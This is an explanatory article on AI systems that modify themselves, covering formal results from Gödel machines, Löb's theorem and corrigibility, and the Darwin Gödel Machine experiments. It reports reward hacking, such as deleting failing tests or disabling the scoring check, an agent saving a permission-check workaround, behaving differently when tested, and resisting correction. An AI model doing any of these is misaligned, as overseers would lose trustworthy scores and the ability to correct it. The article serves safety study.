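# Ethical and safety concerns raised by recursive, self-modifying, closed-loop AI systems

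## Self-modification, recursion and closed loops: the basic ideas

Recursive, self-modifying, closed-loop AI systems change parts of themselves, use the changed version to make further changes, and respond to the effects of their own earlier output. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made such systems practical, because a model that can write code and instructions can also write its own. Developers usually test one version of a program and then release that version. A system that keeps changing after the test raises safety concerns because it may lose a safeguard that the test confirmed, or pass a mistake on to every later version. It also raises ethical concerns, because people who chat with it may be training it without having agreed to, and because it is hard to say who is responsible for harmful behaviour that results from a long series of automatic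 changes.

### Three separate features

In a closed loop, a system's outputs affect its own later inputs or updates. A thermostat is the usual example. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the chosen setting, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, which changes later readings, and eventually the thermostat switches the heater off. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs from six to eight whatever the temperature. Although the thermostat reacts to its own effects, its switching rule stays the same.

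Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own prompts, memory, tools, code, weights or improvement procedure. For example, a coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using files and a command line to work through a programming task in many steps. While fixing a bug, the agent might write a short script that finds every call to a given function, then save it in a folder of tools that it loads at the start of each task. This gives the agent a new ability in later tasks, although nobody has retrained the model. If the agent had discarded the script after fixing the bug, it would not have modified itself. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an agent's lasting configuration from the plans and working notes that it discards when a task ends.

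Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system improves the means of making later improvements or of building its successors. A new tool makes the coding agent better at programming, but not necessarily at making tools. Its self-improvement would be recursive if it rewrote the routine that decides which scripts to save, and the new routine led to better tools than the old one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this usage to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who in the 2000s defined the term as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve.

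Much of what is called recursive self-improvement leaves the improvement procedure itself unchanged. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), the procedure that produces and selects changes stays fixed in most work on self-improving robots, and its quality limits how much the robot can gain. Demonstrating recursion requires a controlled comparison. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) requires that the old and new procedures start from the same version of the system, with the same experience and budget, and that the new procedure produce the better system across a range of tasks. A rising score is weaker evidence, because a fixed procedure can raise scores for a long time.

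Recursion can also happen across several components, without a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware, in which gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Each version built from an earlier one is called a generation.

### What a system can change

Ren and colleagues divide an agent into two parts. The weights are the numbers inside the model, which training sets and which determine its output. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that turn it into an agent. A finer division, from the shallowest part to the deepest, looks like this:

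| Part | What it is | A change the system might make |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions that the model reads before each task | Adds an instruction to run all tests before finishing |
| Memory | Notes and records from earlier tasks | Records that a user prefers short answers |
| Tools | Programs that the model can call | Saves a script for later use |
| Scaffold as a whole | The control code that ties prompts, memory and tools together | Allows itself ten attempts at a failed step instead of three |
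| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Writes training examples and trains on them |
| Evaluator | The person, test or model that scores the system or decides whether a change stays | Rewrites the test that each new version must pass |
| Improvement procedure | The method that proposes, tests and adopts changes | Drops a security check from the steps for adopting a tool |

The deeper a change is, the more of the system's later behaviour it can affect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that keeps one unsafe skill, which affects the tasks that use it, with an agent that revises its rules for admitting skills so that they skip the security checks, which affects many later updates. Deeper changes are also generally harder to repair. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo than changes to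 weights, whose effects spread through everything the model does. But this order is only rough, because one line in a prompt can do great damage if it tells an agent to ignore its permissions.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that "better" in self-improvement always means better according to some evaluator. A system that can change its evaluator can therefore appear to improve by lowering the standard. Chen, Wang and Qu see the greatest safety stakes in systems that both rewrite their own standard and run without human review.

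### Persistence, scope and closure

Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems along three dimensions. Persistence is how long the effects of a change last, from a single task to later versions of the system. Mutable scope is which parts the system can change. Loop closure is how much of the improvement cycle the system carries out without outside intervention. The cycle consists of setting tasks, getting feedback, proposing changes, choosing among them, and applying them.

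Scope, persistence and closure do not always increase together. A chatbot that drafts, criticises and redrafts an essay without human help has high closure within that session, but it changes only the essay and keeps nothing afterwards. An assistant whose memory file lasts for years, with the user approving each entry, has high persistence but narrow scope and little closure. If a company's AI proposes changes to the code that trains its next model, the scope is wide and the effects last across model generations, but the loop stays open because engineers review every change. Calling all of these systems "self-improving" hides differences that matter for safety.

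A mistake can become lasting when an agent saves it for reuse. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't save it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for finishing the task, and uses it again in later jobs. A model trained on the records of those jobs may then learn the workaround too. No attacker is involved, and the evaluator rewards finished tasks, as its designers intended. This is an example of misevolution, harmful change that arises from an agent's own learning and self-modification.

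### How an error grows or fades

A small calculation shows why the openness of the loop matters. Suppose an agent's memory holds some number of wrong notes, $E_0$. In each round the agent builds new notes on old ones, which multiplies the number of wrong notes by $g$. A check from outside then removes a share $c$ of them. After $n$ rounds the number is

$$E_n = E_0\,[g(1-c)]^n$$

With $g = 1.2$ and no check, the error grows 6.2-fold in ten rounds. With a check that removes a quarter of the wrong notes each round, the multiplier falls to $1.2 \times 0.75 = 0.9$, and after ten rounds the error has shrunk to 0.35 of its original size. The error stays constant when the check removes a fraction $c = 1 - 1/g$ of the wrong notes each round, here one-sixth. A weaker check only slows the growth, and at $c = 0.1$ the error still more than doubles in ten rounds. Timing also matters, since running the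 25% check just once, after the tenth round, would leave the error at 4.6 times its starting size.

The numbers are invented, and real errors do not grow at a constant rate. The threshold, though, has a counterpart in a model of AI capability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats recursive improvement as a property of a whole research system, people included, and derives a "reproduction number" for it:

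$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a better AI raises the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives the development process, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the value is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev adds that fast progress proves little either way, because a laboratory can move quickly on human effort and computing power alone, and progress just past the threshold looks at first like ordinary acceleration. The wrong notes are also easy to miss for the first few rounds at $c = 0.1$, because they increase by only 8% a round.

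In the formula, $c$ stands for external correction, meaning a check that can stop or reverse a change, that the system cannot alter, and that does not depend on the system's own reports. An inspector who can only write a memo does not meet this definition, and neither does a test suite the agent can edit or a supervisor who reads only the agent's summary of its work. Gong and colleagues add that using a different evaluator does not guarantee independence, because two evaluators may share a blind spot. For errors in that blind spot, $c$ is zero however strict the check is elsewhere.

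### Systems that respond to their observers

An observer is anyone or anything whose reaction is used to judge or change the system. The two main kinds are users and evaluators. A system takes its observers into account when their reactions, or information about them, change what it does.

This can happen without any awareness on the system's part. If a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, and flattering answers earn higher ratings, the next version will flatter more, whether or not the model has anything like a wish to please. Reward hacking, which some papers call objective hacking, can also happen without awareness. The system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A more direct route is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which may change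 how it behaves.

In all these cases the measurement stops being independent of the thing it measures. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1 of 100 tests. If it behaves the same way everywhere, that figure is a fair estimate of its conduct in ordinary use. If it recognises tests and takes more care in them, the figure describes only its conduct in tests, and ten thousand more tests of the same kind would make it more precise but not a better guide to ordinary use. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the evaluator that selects changes separate from the one that assesses safety, and rescoring saved versions of the system with each new version of the evaluator. This catches an evaluator whose standards drift, but it is much less effective against a system that can recognise the evaluator.

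The idea that the observer belongs inside the system under study comes from second-order cybernetics. Cybernetics studies control and communication in living things and machines, and its basic object is the loop of sensing and acting seen in a thermostat. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster took up a suggestion by the anthropologist Margaret Mead that cyberneticians apply their principles to themselves. His 1979 address *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* called the study of observed systems first-order cybernetics and the study of observing systems second-order cybernetics. He argued against the scientific rule that an observer's properties must stay out of the description, giving the example that if a Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting.

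Von Foerster's work on the observer's position is useful for thinking about AI evaluation. An evaluator whose score decides which version survives is part of the loop, and its blind spots help shape the next generation. He also concluded that the claim to objectivity makes no sense at all, but concerns about AI tests don't depend on a claim that strong, and some tests are plainly better evidence than others. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) called objectivity a popular device for avoiding responsibility, because it reduces the observer to a copying machine. By that reasoning, a company that keeps a change because the score went up is still responsible for its choice of score.

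### From Wiener and Good to the control-theory argument

People worried about machines outpacing their makers long before language models existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy based on past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that people may give a machine a goal that only resembles what they want, and that the machine may work too fast for them to notice in time. His example was a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If nobody can interrupt the machine, Wiener argued, its goal must be the one people want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The two dangers make each other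 worse, because a badly stated goal does limited harm while someone can still step in, and a fast machine may leave no time to do so.

The recursive idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. This condition applies whether or not an explosion occurs. An explosion does not follow from the premises alone, because the gains can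 die out if each advance is harder than the last, which is what the $\sigma$ in Burtsev's formula represents.

Early attempts to build such systems relied on people. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s that could rewrite and test its own problem-solving rules. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed bad rules by hand.

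*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post by Gordon Seidoh Worley (2024), proposed limits on AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that includes a human. An open-loop system carries out plans but cannot revise them in light of the results. It depends on someone else to improve it, which gives people a chance to apply their judgement. Worley guessed, without calculating it, that a moratorium might make people 20% safer.

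Worley listed the main objections in the same post. No physical system is fully open-loop. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them, and a language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through its memory. A closed-loop system might also pass for an open one until it is too late to control it. Even an open-loop AI can become dangerous, because the people who improve it are part of a larger loop. Readers added other objections in the comments on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. One wanted to reserve the term "closed-loop" for systems that receive an evaluation of their output, which would exclude a chatbot that only rereads its own replies. The definition given earlier includes that chatbot. The same reader noted that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, within fixed limits on the size and speed of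 the controller's adjustments.

The factory example is the strongest argument against a general ban, because its controllers are closed loops that operate within bounds set by engineers. Worley's concern is still warranted for loops that can change their own bounds or run many rounds before anyone checks them. Developers have mostly responded with safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie required safeguards to levels of capability or risk, rather than with a moratorium on closed loops.

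As of late 2026, research agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine combine all three features on a small scale. That system edits its own code and builds on the versions that test well. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that a person still audits the results of nearly all the systems described, and that fully closed loops are rare. However, the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see only what those companies publish.

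## The Gödel machine: can a system keep its goals while rewriting itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a design that nobody has fully built. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is worth making. The name honours Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formulas can refer to themselves. The design matters for safety because requiring proof sets a very high bar for change, so if any system can keep its original goal while rewriting itself, this one should be able to.

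### How the machine works

The machine starts with an initial program, $p$, which has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, however poor. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms written into $p$. These describe what each hardware instruction does, what earns a reward and what costs something, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the starting contents of memory, which include $p$ itself. The last axioms define the utility function, which expresses the machine's goal as a number. Typically this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

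$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ the present time and $T$ the end of the machine's lifetime.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. A program can extend a proof only by quoting an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so an invalid step cannot get in. Alongside the proof it writes a candidate rewrite of $p$. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof has this form, for some time $t_1$ in the near future:

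$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{keep running } p \text{ at } t_1)$$

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything in $p$. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose first learning algorithm needs a long set-up phase, in an environment that rewards each lever press. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing the lever.

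The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of continuing to run $p$, already includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later, because running $p$ means continuing to search. A proof that switching now is better therefore shows that switching has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, this holds for every rewrite the machine carries out, provided its utility function can be formalized and its axioms are consistent. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because the utility of a change includes the effects of all the further changes it leads to. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

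The theorem depends on the machine's axioms, which can be consistent and still false. A machine with a false axiom about its environment may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also applies whether or not the goal is a good one. A Gödel machine running Wiener's bottle factory would use its proofs to make ever more bottles. The proof searcher is not an external correction, because it is part of the code that the machine can rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete it to save time when endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward.

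Gödel's incompleteness results impose a further limit. Any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must skip good rewrites whose value it cannot prove. A real machine must also skip those it cannot prove in time. Schmidhuber was not worried, because he thought humans cannot do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt unproven changes because they pass tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same, using benchmark scores instead of proofs.

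A better checking procedure would not remove the limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that there can be no universal certifier, meaning a program that correctly decides, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. The proof relies on self-reference. A modified agent can run the certifier on itself and then make the verdict wrong by behaving badly if it is "improvement" and well if it is not. A system that requires proof avoids this problem by rejecting every change it cannot prove to be an improvement, including some good ones.

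### Why proof does not give trust in a successor

A different problem appears when a system hands decisions to a later version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the simplest way to formalise this.

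Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and takes an action only if it finds a proof in $T$ that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, since working them all out would mean doing the successor's thinking for it. So it needs a general argument:

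1. If the successor takes an action, there is a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. Therefore the action is safe.

The agent acts only on what $T$ proves, so $T$ would have to prove the second line. If $\Box\varphi$ means "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$", the second line amounts to $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$. But Löb showed that $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove.

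To see why, assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for some $\varphi$. Gödel's technique lets us construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent, in $T$, to "if there is a proof of $L$, then $\varphi$", or $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$. The rest takes five steps:

1. Suppose there were a proof of $L$. Then there would also be a proof of its equivalent, $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. A proof is a finite text that $T$ can check, so if there were a proof of $L$, there would also be a proof of $\Box L$. Together with step 1 this would give a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
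3. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Chaining the two gives $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
4. But $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$ is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ has now proved $L$, with no supposition left over.
5. Since there is a proof of $L$, $T$ also proves $\Box L$, and step 3 then yields $\varphi$.

The argument applies to any statement $\varphi$. A theory with an axiom saying that whatever it proves is true can therefore prove that $0=1$, and can prove "this action is safe" whether or not the action is safe. An agent that added such an axiom about its own proofs would end up approving everything.

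Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it applies only to rewrites for which a proof exists, but Löb's theorem may leave few such proofs to find. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them turns out well, and a general argument that it does would require the system to prove that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out if the system is consistent.

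One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. If a theory $T_1$ consists of $T$ plus the axiom "whatever $T$ proves is true", an agent using $T_1$ can justify a successor that uses $T$, but not one that uses $T_1$. An agent that starts with a theory built by repeating this step 20 times can therefore approve 20 generations of successors, but each would use a weaker logic than the last, even though the system is supposed to be improving. Designers could instead prevent the system from modifying its proof checker. No version would then need to prove that the checker is reliable, but the machine could no longer rewrite every part of itself.

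A third approach gives up certainty and uses probabilistic reasoning, for which, as Stuart Armstrong observed, Löb's theorem does not hold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It counts one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. It considers agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, so there is no later self to trust. In a harder version, it decides case by case, knowing only that its later choices will follow the same rule.

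The harder version comes with two restrictions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must know how good its best future action will be without knowing which action it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before choosing it. They present the results as mathematical sketches, far from practical advice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* has an even weaker requirement, only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

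### Three ways of judging a change of goal

Löb's theorem is about what a system can prove. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what a system would want. They imagined agents that could change themselves in any way at any time, and that always chose the action with the highest expected value. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and also a utility function or a policy for the next step. (A policy is the rule that picks actions.) Whether it will tamper with its own goal turns out to depend on a detail of how it calculates the value of an action:

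$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]$$

In each line, $u$ scores the present step between 0 and 1, and $V$ is the value of everything after it, calculated by the same method. The discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever goal it will have by then ($u_{t+1}$). An ignorant agent uses its present goal, but forecasts as if its present policy $\pi$ would keep choosing its actions even after a modification. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but forecasts that the modified policy $\pi_{t+1}$ will choose the actions.

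Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, good play scores an average of 0.6 per step, and an agent with no reason to play well scores 0.1. A steady score of $x$ per step has a total value of $x/(1-\gamma)$, which here is $10x$.

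| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10, because the new goal gives every step full marks | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6, because it expects to go on playing well | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1, because it foresees bad chess and still values good chess | Keeps it |

Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to change its goal. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may damage itself by accident. For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy it adopts will serve the original goal as well as the first policy would have. It may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

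Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will leave its utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict gain and show that even an agent that breaks ties at random makes only harmless changes.

They also concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the agent is defined as maximising the original goal with full knowledge of what its changes will do. The theorem does not stop the chess agent from hacking the chessboard program so that it reports wins, because that changes the agent's input, not its goal. The theorem also assumes a clear distinction between changing oneself and acting on the world, but an agent that persuades its operator to change its settings does both. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, criticise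 models that separate the agent from its environment in this way.

### How small errors can compound

The realistic agent also has to be a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed the agent to make small mistakes. Their agent may choose an action whose expected value falls short of the best available by up to $\varepsilon$. If it can modify itself, its loss by step $t$, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

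$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent can lose. The first grows exponentially because of discounting. Viewed from step 1, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates losses of up to $\varepsilon$ may therefore accept a modification that does great damage later.

If $\gamma = 0.9$, the greatest possible value is 10. With an error of 1% of that, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss can reach 0.74 by step 20 and the full 10 by step 45. The loss can grow faster with heavier discounting. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and an error that is still 1% of the greatest possible value, the agent can lose all the value by step 8. An agent that makes the same mistakes but cannot modify itself never loses more than $\varepsilon$, because it still makes its later decisions itself.

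Mistaken knowledge has a milder effect. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong goal or picture of the world loses some value, but self-modification does not increase the loss. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimiser can lose up to 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. This is because it judges every change by a nearly correct goal and rejects changes that look worse.

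These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues do not expect every such agent to do so badly, and they assume that nobody can correct it along the way. Compound loss is a simpler example of gradual decline, though the mechanism in their theorem is different. If each of 20 changes removes 5% of the remaining performance, the system keeps $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its original performance. A tester who allows a 5% drop from the previous version will pass all 20 changes, while one who allows a 20% drop from the original will stop the process at the fifth.

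That comparison gets harder once the system can revise its own method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a guarantee established for one improvement procedure needs checking again if the procedure that chooses successors changes.

### When the goal is wrong

Preserving a goal through every rewrite is desirable only if the goal was right to begin with. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal preservation is one of the "basic AI drives", tendencies to expect in almost any sufficiently intelligent system, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. The realistic agent behaves as he predicted. It avoids changing its goal for this reason, and it has the same reason to stop anyone else from changing it.

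Suppose the owner of Wiener's factory wants to change the machine's goal from making bottles to making a profit. The machine predicts that it will make another 10,000 bottles if it keeps the old goal and 4,000 if it adopts the new one. Judged by its current goal, the change would lose 6,000 bottles, so the machine will resist if resisting would lose fewer. Researchers call the opposite disposition corrigibility, meaning that a system does not interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down.

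Everitt and colleagues write that a realistic agent will resist correction of a badly specified goal, but this claim appears in their discussion, and their formal model contains only an agent that can change itself, with no operator. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Drawing also on later research into agents that tamper with their rewards, it describes a "formally derived" incentive to modify the human enforcement process whenever that process obstructs an agent's goal. This is convincing for an agent that maximises a fixed goal and can influence the people who oversee it. It does not follow that every capable system is such an agent, or that resisting correction will always benefit such an agent overall.

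Some replies try to build correction into the goal. The utility function could stay fixed but refer to what people want, which the agent has to find out. The owner's objection would then be evidence about the goal, and the agent would have a reason to take it into account. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns, so all the learning has to take place inside a single unchanging function. Even then, an agent with a wrong rule for inferring what people want will resist changes to that rule.

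Designers could also make the agent indifferent to changes in its goals, like the ignorant agent. Such an agent won't resist its operators, but it also has no reason to preserve their ability to correct it, and may leave that ability out of the next version it builds. Rewarding or punishing modifications directly is clumsy. Everitt and colleagues point out that some modifications are useful, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those.

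Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as a matter of the AI's trust in people. A corrigible system would let humans make their own decisions about it, much as a tiling agent leaves its later self alone. This puts both halves of the dilemma in one framework, but their theorems cover only an agent's trust in itself. Trust in people is harder to justify this way because people do not follow the agent's decision rule.

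Even a system that accepts every correction can also lose its ability to generalise as it modifies itself. To generalise is to do well on new cases after seeing a limited number of examples. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that the standard guarantees of generalisation, which hold whatever the source of the data, survive self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could become. Capacity is, roughly, the range of patterns a model can fit. A model with unlimited capacity can memorise any set of examples without learning a rule.

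*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human feedback. An agent may enlarge its own capacity to improve its performance, and reach a state where a limited number of corrections is no longer guaranteed to generalise. Told not to delete one customer's records, it might learn to spare only that customer's. Large neural networks often generalise well without such a guarantee, so the agent may still learn from correction. But its developers can no longer rely on this, and the agent's obedience in the corrected cases would hide any failure to generalise.

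Tětek and colleagues read their result as an argument for more research on corrigibility, and the dilemma strengthens that argument. An agent could be realistic enough to resist its operators and still careless enough to let its goals drift as it rewrites itself. Its operators would then be unable to undo the drift, and each new version would have reason to defend whatever goal it had ended up with. External correction, as defined earlier, does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it works only while the agent cannot interfere with the check. A realistic agent treats the people who run the check as part of its environment, and it may find ways to influence them.

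It is unclear how much of this applies to systems built on language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes the results on goal preservation as conditional and about idealised agents, and leaves open how well the requirements hold up when systems based on language models repeatedly revise and reuse their own improvement methods. Unlike a Gödel machine, a language-model agent has no written utility function to check a rewrite against. Its goal depends on its weights, prompts and memory together, so a change to any of these can shift the goal even if no code mentions it.

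## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its own code, whereas the original Gödel machine would have to prove their value. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a simple coding agent access to its own source code, had it produce modified copies of itself, and scored each copy on programming tasks. The system keeps even copies that score worse than their parents, because their descendants may do better. In one experiment, it produced an agent that earned a perfect score by disabling the check that the score was based on.

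### One iteration, step by step

The search starts with one agent, a short Python program around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program gives the model two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole. An archive holds this agent and all its working descendants. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The search program draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
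2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log of a task it failed, along with the official tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children may face a further 140.
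5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the search program discards it.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight that depends on an agent's score $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and its number of working children $n$:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This helps the search escape dead ends. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents.

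The agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow. It could not change the underlying model's weights, which stayed frozen, the outer search, which chose the parents and ran the archive, or the instructions for the diagnosis in step 2. Zhang and colleagues still regard the process as recursive because editing one's own code is a programming task, so a better programmer should also be better at improving itself.

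During the diagnosis, o1 had access to tests that were hidden from the agent, so its proposals could have passed on the answers. Its instructions were to propose improvements that would work on any project, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes.

### What the scores show

The researchers tested the agents on real bug reports from open-source Python projects (SWE-bench) and programming exercises in several languages (Polyglot). Over 80 iterations, the SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full set of Polyglot exercises, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best evolved agent solved 30.7%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering improvements that let later agents view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

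Two baselines each removed one component of the system. In one, the starting agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working version.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, tasks used in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

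The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A version whose editor never improved gained 19, which leaves 11 for recursion. The share of child agents that could still edit code was also higher in the full system, at 51.3% compared with 32.5% with the fixed editor. Both results suggest that the agents got better at modifying themselves. But the comparison was unequal, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and each baseline about $10,000.

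The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent did about equally well on both, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. An agent picked for the highest of many noisy scores was probably lucky or suited to those particular tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be too high for the same reason.

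Some of the gains carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot did only slightly better than the starting agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% compared with 35.6%.

All these scores are now out of date. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved the scaffold around a small open-weight model and raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Their system compares records from several tasks or several agents before proposing a change, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine considers one failure at a time.

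### The agent that removed the markers

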